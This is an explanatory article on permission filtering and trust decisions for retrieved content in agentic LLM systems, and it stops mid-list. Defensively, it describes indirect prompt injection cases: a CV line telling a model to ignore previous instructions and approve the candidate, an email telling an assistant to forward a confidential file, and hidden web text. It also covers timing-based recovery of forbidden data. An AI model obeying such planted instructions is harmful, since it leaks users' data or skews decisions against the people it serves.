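# Access control and trust decisions for retrieved content in agentic LLM systems

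## What retrieval does in an agent, and the two trust decisions it raises

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. It is trained on text collected up to some date, which normally does not include a company's private contracts, emails and personnel files. For most office work, other software therefore has to find the relevant documents and add them to the model's input along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). More recently, developers have begun to build agents by running a model in a loop where it can call tools (a search index, a mailbox, a database), read the results and choose its next step.

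Each item an agent retrieves requires two decisions: whether the user may receive it, and how far its text may influence what the agent does. People often treat these as one question about whether a document is "safe", which causes confusion because a document can be safe in one respect and dangerous in the other.

### How a document reaches the model

Long before anyone asks a question, a program copies documents from where people keep them and splits each one into passages, or chunks, of perhaps a few hundred words. Small chunks match a question more exactly but lose the surrounding text that explains them, while large chunks keep that text but use more of the model's limited input. Chunks of any size are copies, and they don't keep the original file's access permissions unless someone builds the pipeline to preserve them.

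A separate model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The list typically runs to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training arranges these lists so that passages on similar matters point in similar directions, and the index stores each list beside its chunk. When a query arrives, the same model embeds the query, and the search compares the two directions. A common measure is cosine similarity:

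$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

If each vector had two numbers instead of a thousand, a query at (0.6, 0.8) and a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A chunk at (1, 0) would score 0.6. Top-*k* search sorts all chunks by score and returns the *k* highest, where *k* is a small number that the developer picks. Some systems match keywords instead, and some combine both methods and then re-sort the results with another model.

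The software around the model pastes the selected chunks into the context, which is all the text the model receives on one call. The context consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request, the retrieved chunks and any earlier results, joined into one continuous sequence. The developer may put a heading such as "Document 3" above a chunk, but the heading is also text in that sequence.

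In an agent, retrieval is one tool among several, and the loop runs like this:

1. The software sends the context to the model.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments (for instance, a search and the words to search for).
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
4. The software sends the longer context to the model, and so on until an answer comes.

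Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, treat such a run as a chain of steps, each with a model call $m$, a tool call $t$ and a response $r$:

$$(m_1, t_1, r_1) \to (m_2, t_2, r_2) \to \dots \to (m_n, \varnothing, r_n)$$

The empty sign marks the last step, where the model calls no tool and the run ends. Normally, $r_1$ stays in the context, which matters for security because a passage the agent fetched at the first step is still there at the ninth, when the agent may be writing an email.

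The loop also prevents an administrator from approving a list of documents before the work begins, as was possible with simple question-answering. As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) observes, the model decides when to query, what to query for and how to act on the result, so nobody knows in advance which documents a run will touch. The text of one document can even determine the next search. The checks therefore have to run on each item while the agent is working.

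### Permission and influence

Permission depends on the document and the requester, meaning the authenticated person or service the agent is working for. Influence depends on where the text came from and what the agent is about to do with it.

Even when a system is allowed to read a document, the document may contain text that should not influence the result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The recruiter is entitled to read the CV, but the hidden line should not affect who gets the interview.

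The opposite case can arise when three departments (finance, engineering and legal) share one index, as in an experiment by Arceo and Narsing. Suppose a finance user asks about something that the engineering documents cover. Even if trusted colleagues wrote those documents and put nothing deceptive in them, so that an engineer's agent could sensibly rely on them, the finance user is still not allowed to see them.

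Computer security has long called these two concerns confidentiality and integrity. A confidentiality rule stops secret information from reaching people who lack clearance for it, and an integrity rule stops untrusted information from influencing decisions that need to be trustworthy. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting agents' stored memory, follows 1970s work by Denning and Biba in treating integrity as the mirror image of confidentiality. It aims to let text written by an untrusted party cause a sensitive action only if the user has explicitly approved the exact value the action will use. Under this rule, a user who approves "paying the invoice" has not yet approved the bank account number on it.

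Permission is usually a yes-or-no decision, but influence rarely is, because an agent that compares prices has to let the prices affect the comparison, whoever wrote them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. It also requires the data that the agent passes to its tools to respect limits based on provenance, the record of who wrote an item, where it came from and what has happened to it since. Finally, the agent's reasoning must withstand adversarial influence from untrusted data. The paper allows for delegation, so a user who writes "follow this recipe" has authorised the steps of the recipe within the scope of the task. Those steps may include setting the oven temperature but not opening the mailbox.

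The requirement about reasoning looks like the hardest to enforce. The same paper mentions an agent that reviews a submitted research paper, where the submission has to inform the verdict. A reader can point to a request for a high score in the submission, but slanted framing is harder to identify because it is spread through the whole text.

Neither decision settles whether an item is true, so someone still has to check the facts. A price list from the company's own finance department can pass both and be two years out of date, while an anonymous web page that should not control any action may have the right price. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, separates what influenced an outcome from what supports it. It notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false memory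 can cause an action while supporting nothing.

### The vocabulary of permission

A permission check begins with authentication, which establishes who is asking, for example by a password or a signed token from the company's login service. The next step, authorization, determines whether that requester may have a given item or perform a given action. Even a well-designed authorization rule gives the wrong answer if it runs on the wrong identity. Arceo and Narsing therefore include among the assumptions behind their security claims that the login service maps each token to the right tenant, the customer or department that shares the system with others.

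The oldest way to record permissions is the access-control list (ACL), which names the people, groups or roles allowed to receive a document. Maintaining lists of individual names takes a lot of work in a sizable company, and administrators have several ways to state permissions more generally.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. If buyers may read supplier contracts, the system only has to check whether a user is a buyer. This is easy to audit but rather coarse, since every buyer can read every contract unless the company creates more roles. Attribute-based access control is finer. As Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the system evaluates attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. A policy might let purchasing staff read a contract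 if it belongs to their region and they are using a company laptop.

Relationship-based access control grants access according to a user's relationship with a resource rather than the user's role, as the authorization vendor Aserto explains. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, Google's system for storing and evaluating access-control lists for hundreds of its services, including Calendar, Drive and Maps. *What is Google Zanzibar?*, from OpenFGA, an open-source project that follows the same design, reduces the basic check to whether user U is related to object O via relation R. One relation can include another, so if a document's viewers include its editors, recording someone as an editor also lets her read it. Relations can also form chains, as when a person belongs to a team that may view a folder containing a contract. Deleting one link removes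 the person's access to everything she could reach only through that link.

Larger systems usually use separate components to decide whether a request is allowed and to enforce that decision. The policy decision point (PDP) evaluates the rules, and the policy enforcement point (PEP) lets the request through or blocks it. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardised the messages between the two. The PEP sends a subject (such as a user), an action (read), a resource (contract 123) and, optionally, circumstances such as the time of day, in a field called "context" that is unrelated to a model's context. The PDP returns true or false, and the PEP must block the request if the answer is false. When one message bundles several checks and one of them runs into an error, the answer for that check defaults to false. Engineers call this failing closed, which means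 refusing when a check cannot be completed.

For an agent, where the enforcement point sits matters as much as the rules. It has to be between the index and the context, because even a decision point with flawless rules protects nothing if the search tool never calls it.

A right to read content also doesn't include a right to pass it on. *Privacy Conductor* builds on contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as the fit between a flow of information and its setting. The theory describes each flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, all of which must conform to the norms of the setting. Suppose an agent reads a contract on behalf of a buyer, who may see it, and then sends a summary to a rival supplier. The check on the buyer covered the first flow but not the second, which has a different recipient.

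### Why a relevance score cannot decide permission

Arceo and Narsing state the condition for secure retrieval in one line. For a query $q$, a user $u$ and a collection of documents $D$, the system should return only

$$\{\,d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u,d) = \text{permit}\,\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the relevance threshold and $P$ is the authorization policy, which returns permit or deny. A document must satisfy both conditions. A top-*k* search doesn't set $\theta$ directly, but its effective value is just below the score of the lowest-ranked chunk returned.

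Ranking cannot replace $P$ because relevance, as the formula defines it, depends on $q$ and $d$ but not on $u$. Suppose a buyer and the head of personnel type the same question about severance terms. The search computes the same score for a given severance letter both times, but the policy permits only the head of personnel to see it. Any rule based on the score alone must return the letter to both or to neither, so it makes the wrong decision for one of them. Ranking also cannot account for changes in access over time, because a document's embedding stays the same when an administrator withdraws someone's access.

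Ranking cannot enforce permissions because it only puts documents in order. A developer might add the user's job title to the query, or train the ranking on records of who opened what. Either would change the scores and might make forbidden documents come up less often. But a top-*k* search fills all *k* places, so if the index holds few good matches, it can still return forbidden documents that rank low.

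In an experiment with three departments, Arceo and Narsing created 100 synthetic documents for each department and ran 300 queries in which a user from one department asked for another's material. Without a permission check, between 98% and 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden chunk, while none did with a check on the user's attributes. The search was not malfunctioning. The leak rate was so high largely because the queries targeted forbidden subjects, which a search that works properly should find. In a separate test with artificial embeddings that made the departments' documents almost indistinguishable (a similarity of about 0.95), the unchecked search leaked on 52% of queries.

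Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything it receives. They conclude that the software has to check permissions before it assembles the context, rather than rely on the model not to reveal a forbidden chunk. Applying the check without degrading the search results is a separate problem.

### The confused deputy and indirect prompt injection

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how influence goes wrong. It tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and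 gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

As Hardy explains it, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not indicate which it meant to use for which file, so no break-in was needed. The term "confused deputy" has since come to mean any program with legitimate authority that someone else induces to misuse it. Hardy was not satisfied with the obvious patches, because checking for the billing file's name would miss other sensitive files, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people who had good reason to write there. The last time he wrote out the rules for opening a file, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry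 the right to use it. To misuse the compiler under that system, the user would have had to give it a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

An agent is in much the same position as that compiler. It often calls its tools with its own credentials, which Arceo and Narsing list as a route by which data leaks between tenants, and it takes in names, addresses and requests from several parties at once. It is also weaker than the compiler, which received the file name in a slot meant for file names. A model's context has no comparable slot to separate a request from a passage that happens to contain one.

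Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker without access to an LLM system can plant instructions in data that the system is likely to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection. Until then, most people had thought of prompt injection as a user typing hostile instructions to a model. With indirect injection, an agent reads the planted instructions and may follow them as if its user had given them. An attacker can put such text on a public web page, in an email or in a code repository, and a short first instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. In their tests, web page text that was invisible to a human reader affected the version of Bing Chat that ran in the browser's sidebar. The tests used systems from early 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would obey, but retrieved text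 still enters the context by the same route.

SQL injection is a similar problem, in which attackers type database commands into web forms. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the user's input as a command. David C warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection, because a language model has no internal division between instructions and data and only predicts the next token (a small piece of text). He calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, so designers have to reduce its likelihood and the damage it does.

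An injected instruction can also leak confidential data even when a permission check works correctly. Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email, access her files and send messages, a combination that Greshake and colleagues had already considered. An attacker sends her an email that tells the assistant to forward a confidential file. The owner is allowed to read the file, so a check of her permissions allows the retrieval, and the assistant sends the file to the attacker. The check still limits the loss, because the attacker cannot use the email to obtain anything the owner could not retrieve herself.

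### An example: Ana and the two suppliers

The following case is invented. Ana is a buyer at a manufacturing company. Her assistant is an agent that can search the company's index and the web, read her mailbox and send email from her address. She asks it to compare the offers of two suppliers and draft a reply. The assistant searches, and six items come back:

- (A) the company's buying policy, which sets out how buyers must compare offers;
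- (B) an offer from one of the suppliers, with a line in it addressed to the assistant;
- (C) a severance letter from the personnel department (HR) to a former buyer, which matches the query because it mentions both suppliers;
- (D) a contract with the other supplier, from which an administrator withdrew Ana's access yesterday;
- (E) a public web page on current prices for the goods in question;
- (F) a note that the assistant itself stored last week, summarising item B.

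All six items score well. The control layer sits between the search and the model. It is the software outside the model that decides what enters the context and which actions may run. It has received the six items but has not yet passed any to the model.

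## Filtering documents by permission at retrieval time

The search found six items for Ana, but two of them, the severance letter and the contract she lost access to yesterday, must not reach the model. Software can filter them out when it builds the index, when it sends the query, during the database's search, or after the results come back. The choice affects both how reliably the software excludes forbidden material and how much permitted material Ana receives.

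*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026), a study of attacks on databases, writes $P(Q(D))$ for running a query $Q$ on all the data $D$ and then applying a permission filter $P$ to the result. In the same notation, filtering first would be $Q(P(D))$. A query for every document containing the word "invoice" returns the same documents in either order, but a top-10 search can return different ones. Filtering first returns the ten best chunks that Ana may see, while filtering afterwards returns only those of the ten best chunks overall that she may see, and there may be none.

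### Attaching permission data to each chunk

Permission data has to be attached to documents at ingestion, when the software copies them into the index, so that the filter has something to test. In Arceo and Narsing's system, this step tags each document with the attributes of the tenant that owns it, and every chunk inherits the tag. Each chunk then carries fields such as the owner, the department and the permitted groups. These fields take up little space. Most of the effort goes into writing the pipeline, which has to read permissions from a file share, a mail system and a wiki that may all express them differently.

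A developer can copy a document's permissions onto each chunk, or copy only the document's identifier and check it with an authorization service at search time. Copied permissions are fast to test because they sit beside the vector, but they go out of date. If Ana has lost access to a contract since the index last copied permissions two days ago, the contract's chunks still list her as a reader. Looking up permissions by identifier avoids this problem, but every search then depends on the service being available.

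Listing groups instead of people helps when Ana leaves the purchasing department, because an administrator can remove her from one group without changing any chunks. It doesn't help with an exception for one person and one contract, like the one Ana had. Arceo and Narsing assume that ownership data never changes after ingestion. This is reasonable for which department owns a contract, but not for who may read it at a given time.

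Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, measured one source of delay by comparing a design that keeps document details and vectors in separate stores with one that keeps both in a single PostgreSQL database. With separate stores, the updates to a document's details and its vector were an average of 3.54 milliseconds apart. With a single database there was no gap, because both changes took effect in one transaction. The measurement covers only the time after a change has reached the system. If a nightly job copies permissions from the company's file share, Ana's old permission can remain in effect for hours under either design.

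All the filters below also depend on the labels being right, which is a question of who sets them.

### A separate index for each group

The coarsest way to filter by permission is to give each department its own index. The software looks up the requester's department, sends the query to that department's index and returns the top *k* chunks. If the software picks the right index, a forbidden chunk cannot appear in the results because the index doesn't contain it.

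Keeping a separate index for each group works well when the groups are separate companies that share nothing. Inside one company, a document that five departments may read needs five copies, and someone has to update or delete all five together. A person who belongs to several groups needs several searches, whose results must then be merged. Building one index for each combination of groups avoids the merging, but ten overlapping groups allow 1,023 combinations. Arceo and Narsing also object to giving each tenant its own copy of the whole system, because the cost then grows with the number of tenants rather than with usage.

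In their test with near-identical artificial embeddings, they also compared separate indexes with a filter on a shared index. Both designs had a Recall@5 of 1.000, meaning that the wanted chunks were always among the top five, and both always ranked a wanted chunk first. Precision, the share of returned chunks that were wanted, was 0.200 for the separate indexes and 0.433 for the filtered shared index. The filter's precision was probably higher because it returned fewer chunks, not because it found better ones. One wanted chunk in a list of five gives a precision of 0.2, but a filter that removes chunks without replacing them shortens the list, and a mix of two-chunk and three-chunk lists with one wanted chunk each could average 0.433.

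Indexes can also be too narrow, hiding material that the requester is allowed to see. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of permissions on what agents store, tested a design that kept each session in its own silo. That design leaked nothing, but its Recall@5 for material the requester was entitled to see was 0.233 lower than that of two designs that checked permission before ranking.

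### Pre-filtering on a list of permitted documents

A shared index avoids the duplication if each search is restricted to documents the requester may read. In pre-filtering, the software first gets a list of all these documents from the authorization service. It then passes the list to the search along with the query, and the search ranks only chunks from the listed documents. Because the permission filter is applied before the query, as in $Q(P(D))$, the requester gets a full list of results whenever enough permitted chunks exist.

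*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), a blog post on RAG, argues for authorizing before retrieving and for keeping authorization deterministic and outside the language model. *Authorization-First Retrieval* (Namboothiri, 2026) makes this order a correctness property, requiring authorization to define the set of candidates before any semantic search. According to Namboothiri, many defences aim for this property without stating it. Separate indexes, permitted lists and conditions inside the database can all satisfy the property, because it specifies an order of operations rather than a product.

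The main drawback is the length of the list. Ana may be able to read 300 documents, which is manageable. But for an auditor who may read 50,000, each with a 36-character identifier, the software must attach 1.8 million characters of identifiers to a ten-word question. It can store the list and reuse it, but a stored list goes out of date, just as a permission copied onto a chunk does. A list from yesterday morning would still include Ana's contract.

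Two failures are easy to overlook. If the authorization service cuts off its list of permitted documents at some maximum length, the search misses some of them without showing an error, but it doesn't expose restricted documents. The second failure can expose them. When a new employee has no permissions, the service returns an empty list, which a carelessly written program may treat as no filter and search everything. The program has to return no results for an empty list, and a developer should test that case.

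### Predicate pushdown and row-level security

In predicate pushdown, the software sends the database a condition to apply while searching, such as "the department is purchasing and the region is Europe", instead of a list of documents. The database receives the query vector and the requester's attributes, and returns the nearest chunks that meet the condition. The condition stays short however many documents it covers, but the database must hold the permission data in a form the condition can test. Access granted through teams and folders is harder to express this way than access based on a department name.

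Budigi and Sirigiri filter and rank documents in a single PostgreSQL query. The query keeps only documents that belong to the right tenant, were updated within the last 60 days, fall in an allowed category and list the user as permitted. It then returns the five closest to the query vector. They tested this on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants, against a design that searched vectors in one table, looked up document details in another and merged the results in application code. When the search specified a tenant and a category, the median time was 0.46 milliseconds for the single query and 1.77 milliseconds for the split design. When the search had no conditions, the two were equally fast.

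Budigi and Sirigiri's leakage result is repeated more often than their latency figures. Over 1,000 queries, the split design returned another tenant's data twice (0.2%) and the single query never did. They produced the leaks by simulating bugs in the application's filter, so the 0.2% reflects the bugs they chose and doesn't estimate how often real systems leak. A difference of two in a thousand could also easily be chance. The better argument for filtering in the database is that it leaves less application code to get wrong.

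A developer can still leave out the permission filter when writing a new query, although Budigi and Sirigiri write that nobody can forget it in their design, because the conditions are part of each query's text. Row-level security prevents this. An administrator attaches the condition to the table once, and the database then adds it to every query on that table. It can still fail if the application doesn't pass the requester's identity to the database, or if the application logs in with an account that the rule exempts, which in PostgreSQL includes the table's owner by default.

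Putting a condition in the query also doesn't guarantee that the database applies it first. Vector databases often speed up searches with an approximate index called HNSW, which links each vector to some of its neighbours so that a search can follow the links towards the closest matches. In pgvector 0.6.0, the PostgreSQL extension that Budigi and Sirigiri used, a search through such an index collects 40 candidates by default and tests the conditions afterwards. If the 20 tenants are equally large, that leaves two permitted rows on average when the query asks for five. PostgreSQL can avoid this by skipping the HNSW index and sorting one tenant's rows directly, and the short query times suggest that it may have done so. Budigi and Sirigiri measured speed and leakage but not recall, so their results can't confirm this.

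They also describe vector databases such as Qdrant and Milvus as leaving permission filters to outside code, whereas Arceo and Narsing recommend both products because they can apply a filter during the search. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because such a database can filter on a department field, but other software has to work out who is asking and which filter applies to them.

### Post-filtering and its arithmetic

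Post-filtering is the easiest method to add to an existing system, because the search itself doesn't change. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the project's official guide, sets out four steps:

1. The user asks the agent a question.
2. The retriever fetches candidate documents.
3. OpenFGA filters the candidates, either by checking for each one whether the user has the "can view" relation to it, or by listing everything the user can read and keeping the overlap.
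4. The software passes only the surviving documents to the model.

To check documents individually, a developer using the LangChain framework wraps the existing retriever in a custom one that collects the candidates, sends them to OpenFGA in a single BatchCheck call and drops the ones that fail. In the LlamaIndex framework, the same check goes between the search and the component that writes the answer. The listing call can also serve as a pre-filter if the software makes it before the search and passes the result to the search. *RAG with Access Control* (Maheshwar, 2026) demonstrates filtering both before and after the search, using the permission database SpiceDB and the vector database Pinecone.

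Because post-filtering can ask about current permissions, it would catch Ana's withdrawn contract even if the index still listed her. Its weakness is the number of results that survive. Suppose that a share $p$ of the chunks similar to the query is permitted, and treat each chunk as independent of the others. A top-*k* search then leaves $kp$ permitted chunks on average, and the chance that it leaves none is

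$$(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 10$, the average is 0.5 chunks, and the chance of an empty result is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The model would then answer without any documents, and the user couldn't tell whether the company has nothing on the subject or she isn't allowed to see it.

The usual remedy is over-fetching, or retrieving more candidates than the model needs. If 5% of candidates pass the permission check, keeping ten on average requires fetching and checking $10/0.05 = 200$. About 45% of searches would still keep fewer than ten. Keeping at least ten in 95% of searches requires fetching a little over 300.

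OpenFGA suggests fetching two to three times the target number of documents. This suits a company where people are allowed to read a third to a half of the documents they search. If they can read only 5%, fetching 30 candidates leaves an average of 1.5 permitted documents, and none about a fifth of the time. Developers should therefore measure the permitted share for each kind of user before choosing a multiple, since the shares for a director and a trainee may differ by a factor of ten.

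The assumption of independence is also too optimistic. Documents on one subject tend to have the same readers, so permitted and forbidden chunks cluster together by subject. Ana may be permitted to read nearly all the chunks similar to a question about purchasing, but if her question touches on personnel matters, the nearest 200 chunks may all be forbidden, while the purchasing document that would have answered it ranks 230th.

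Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with sqlite-vec, a small vector search library that they ran without pushdown. The software fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones:

| Chunks in the index | Recall@5 | Time added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

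No forbidden chunks leaked at any index size, and the filter stayed fast, but at 50,000 chunks the search missed almost everything it should have found. Recall fell tenfold for each tenfold growth in the index. This suspiciously regular pattern suggests that the forbidden chunks in the test were about as similar to the query as the permitted ones, so a fixed-length list of results covered a smaller share of the similar chunks as the index grew. In a real collection, most documents are unrelated to the query, and recall would probably fall more slowly. Arceo and Narsing state that databases with pushdown keep Recall@5 at 1.000 at every size, but all the measurements they tabulate are for sqlite-vec.

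*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* reports exactly the same recall for filtering 20 candidates by permission after ranking as for checking permission before ranking, because the test included only eight distracting items, too few to fill the 20 places. Post-filtering doesn't reduce recall as long as the forbidden items that outrank the wanted one are too few to fill the candidate list. As an index grows, such items will eventually fill the list for some users.

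The same experiment shows how filtering can also improve answers. Without a permission check, 82% of 100,000 contexts contained forbidden items, with an average of 2.7 per affected context. Those items took places that could have gone to permitted ones, and Recall@5 for permitted material was 0.298 lower than with a check before ranking.

A system can avoid guessing how many candidates to fetch by retrieving results in batches and checking each batch until it has ten permitted chunks or has gone through the whole index. For a user with few permissions, this can take thousands of checks, so developers usually set a limit, which again leaves those users with fewer than ten chunks.

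Many systems can reasonably combine a condition on department inside the database with a live check on the results. The condition removes most forbidden chunks with little computation, and the live check catches recent changes affecting the few that remain. In Ana's case, the condition would remove the severance letter and the live check would remove the contract. Arceo and Narsing's software similarly filters the results again even when the database has already applied a condition.

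### The 86.1% figure

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting RAG systems, gives a much higher figure for post-filtering. It reports that fetching the top passages first and checking permissions afterwards still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of "base queries", and attributes the figure to Namboothiri.

The figure is a share of queries, not documents, so one forbidden passage would be enough to count a query. In their discussion of access control, Liu and colleagues don't explain which queries count as base queries, or at what point a passage counts as exposed. The second question matters because a working post-filter removes each forbidden chunk before the model call, so the share of queries in which forbidden text reaches the model should be zero. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* found zero for its post-filter, as did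 Arceo and Narsing for theirs.

The 86.1% most likely counts forbidden passages among the candidates before the filter runs. Namboothiri lists "semantic overfetch" among the ways authorization fails, which fits this reading. If so, the figure measures how much depends on the filter working, and it would be wrong to quote it as the rate at which post-filtered systems leak documents to users.

Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones, and cite Arceo and Narsing, and Budigi and Sirigiri, on the benefits of early checks. The conclusion is sensible, because forbidden text among the candidates can end up in a log, a cache or an error message before the filter removes it. By the survey's count, 92% of the studies report that their defence improves protection, but this evidence is weaker than the figure suggests because researchers almost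 always tested defences they had built themselves.

### Databases where one record has several owners

A document filter assumes that a requester may see all of a document or none of it. In company databases, permissions often differ within a single record. For example, an employee may be allowed to see a supplier's address but not its bank account number. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes three separate checks for agents that query such data: whether the user may access the company or person the question refers to, whether the user's role may use that business area and source, and which fields the software must hide from the user.

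Unlike a document filter, these checks depend on the question. If Ana asks what the company paid "Keller" last year, the software first has to work out which Keller she means. The name may match both a supplier and a company that management is secretly planning to buy. An agent might show her both names and ask her to choose, which would reveal the plan before any query had run. The paper therefore requires the software to check permissions before it selects or displays candidates. A question can also cover both permitted and forbidden data, such as a supplier's prices and its credit rating, and the developer has to decide whether the agent should answer the permitted part or refuse the whole question.

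### Retrieval over a graph

Some systems add a knowledge graph to the vector search. The graph records people, companies and other entities, and links them to one another and to the documents that mention them. The search finds a few chunks by similarity, then follows the links to related material. This helps with questions whose answer is spread over several documents, such as which suppliers have worked with a manager who has since left.

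*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows that this combination leaks in a way that vector search alone doesn't. The requester may have permission to read the first chunk, or seed, but not the documents that its links lead to. In Ana's case, the seed might be the web page on prices, which names one of the suppliers. The supplier's entry in the graph links to every document that mentions the company, including the severance letter. If the software checks permissions only for the seed, the letter enters the context too. This can happen without anyone planting anything, as long as two departments have mentioned the same company.

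Thornton calls the danger Retrieval Pivot Risk and also defines measures of how much data leaks and how much the graph amplifies the leakage compared with vector search alone. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the defence as enforcing authorization at every hop. The software checks whether the requester may see each item before following its links, and abandons the path if they may not.

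Checking permissions only on the final results would take less computation and would keep forbidden text out of the context. But the search could still reach permitted documents through forbidden ones, which can reveal a confidential link between two things that are themselves public. Suppose a confidential memo is the only link between a supplier and a certain law firm. If Ana searches for the supplier and receives a public brochure from the law firm, she can guess that the company is in some dispute.

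The number of permission checks grows quickly with the number of hops. If each item links to 20 others, two hops from a single seed require 20 + 400 = 420 checks, and ten seeds require up to 4,200. Putting the permission condition inside the graph database's traversal avoids most of the calls to an outside service. Either way, the checks depend on accurate labels, and Liu and colleagues note that these defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are randomly wrong.

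### Leaks through counts, ranking and timing

If a search processes forbidden documents before a filter removes them, the results can still reveal something about those documents. The simplest example is a match count. If a results page shows 3 of 41 matches, a user knows that 38 documents she cannot open match her query. If she searched for a colleague's name together with "disciplinary hearing", that number is itself confidential. A short list of results reveals something similar. When a top-10 search over a large index returns only three chunks, the other seven must have been forbidden.

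Scores can also leak information about documents the user isn't allowed to see. Keyword search often gives rare words more weight, such as $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the index and $n$ is the number that contain the word. In an index of 10,000 documents, a word has a weight of 9.2 if it occurs in one document and 8.5 if it occurs in two. If Ana can see one document with the word and the software shows her its score, she could work out that a second exists. Cosine similarity doesn't leak this information, because it depends only on the query and the chunk.

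*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* shows that attackers can recover the forbidden data itself. The attacker measures how long the database takes to process and filter a query in the case study of row-level security, and examines the response in the case study of document-level security. The paper concludes that post-filtering is fundamentally flawed when a database allows rich queries, whose results depend on the data in complex ways, and that the available mitigations help only partly. Similarity search probably counts as a rich query, since it ranks each chunk by its whole content.

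The finding of zero leakage inside the database does not cover these attacks. Budigi and Sirigiri checked the results for another tenant's data but did not test for timing leaks, and Arceo and Narsing explicitly exclude timing and cache attacks from their claims. A database advertised as having row-level security may still run the query on all rows and discard the forbidden ones at the end.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can observe. A millisecond's difference in search time is hard to detect through a chat window, where the model takes several seconds to respond, but much easier to detect for someone who can call the search tool directly thousands of times. The search tool should therefore return neither total counts nor raw scores, and the software should compute word statistics only over documents the requester may see. A small and very sensitive collection, such as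 personnel files, justifies a separate index, because searches by anyone outside the personnel department then never touch those files.

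## Who sets the permissions, and whether a model can

Wherever a permission filter runs, it only compares the requester with a document's label. If the label on the severance letter wrongly lists the purchasing department, the filter passes the letter to Ana's assistant without raising an error. Someone has to label what may be millions of documents correctly. Most companies copy the labels from the systems that already hold the documents. Some researchers have tried having a language model write the labels, or judge access without them.

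### Copying permissions from the source systems

A program called a connector does this copying when it adds documents to the index. Arceo and Narsing call this step policy-aware ingestion and treat it as a layer of protection separate from the check at retrieval time. Several ordinary mistakes can undermine the ingestion step.

The first problem is that a connector can miss a permission change. To save time, it usually copies only the files that have changed since its last run. In many systems, changing who may read a file doesn't alter the file's modification date, so a connector that looks only at the date won't notice that Ana has lost access to the contract. The index then keeps her old permission until somebody edits the contract, which may never happen. Granting access late is much less serious, since it only makes someone wait. A company can therefore send withdrawals to the index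 at once and leave new grants to the nightly run.

Nested groups can cause the filter to deny access it should allow, or allow access it should deny. Suppose the contract's access list includes "Procurement Europe", which contains "Buyers Germany", which contains Ana. If the connector copies only the outer group's name and the filter checks only the groups Ana belongs to directly, she can't see a document she is entitled to. If the connector lists every member by name, the list goes out of date as soon as someone changes jobs. Some file systems also allow explicit refusals ("everyone in this group except Ana"), and a connector that copies only the grants would give Ana access.

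A connector can also accurately copy a permission that was set badly. A personnel manager who wants two colleagues to see a salary spreadsheet may share it with the whole company because that takes one click. This may go unnoticed for years because nobody else opens the folder. Once an agent can search by meaning, anyone in the company who asks about pay may receive the spreadsheet. The filter works correctly here, since the recorded permission includes everyone, so only a review of the source system would fix the problem.

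Some documents, such as scans, email attachments and exports from old databases, arrive with no permissions. Whether a search returns them can depend on how the developer wrote the filter. The filter "department is purchasing" excludes a chunk with no department, but "department is not personnel" includes it in some search engines. The safe rule is to hide documents without permissions until someone assigns them, but this creates a backlog and a strong temptation to have a model assign them instead.

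### A gate that reads only labels

*Privacy Conductor* tests whether a model can set the permissions. It first builds a small decision program, or gate, that behaves completely predictably, so any later error must come from the labels. The gate uses three inputs about the requester: their role, the context in which they hold it, and the people they are assigned to (such as a doctor's patients). It uses three more about the document: its ACL, its sensitivity tier, and the person it is about. The ACL lists only roles, such as "Doctor", not individuals.

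For each document the gate checks that:

1. the requester has an active role;
2. the role is valid in the current context, so a doctor doing administrative work doesn't count as a doctor;
3. the document's ACL includes the role;
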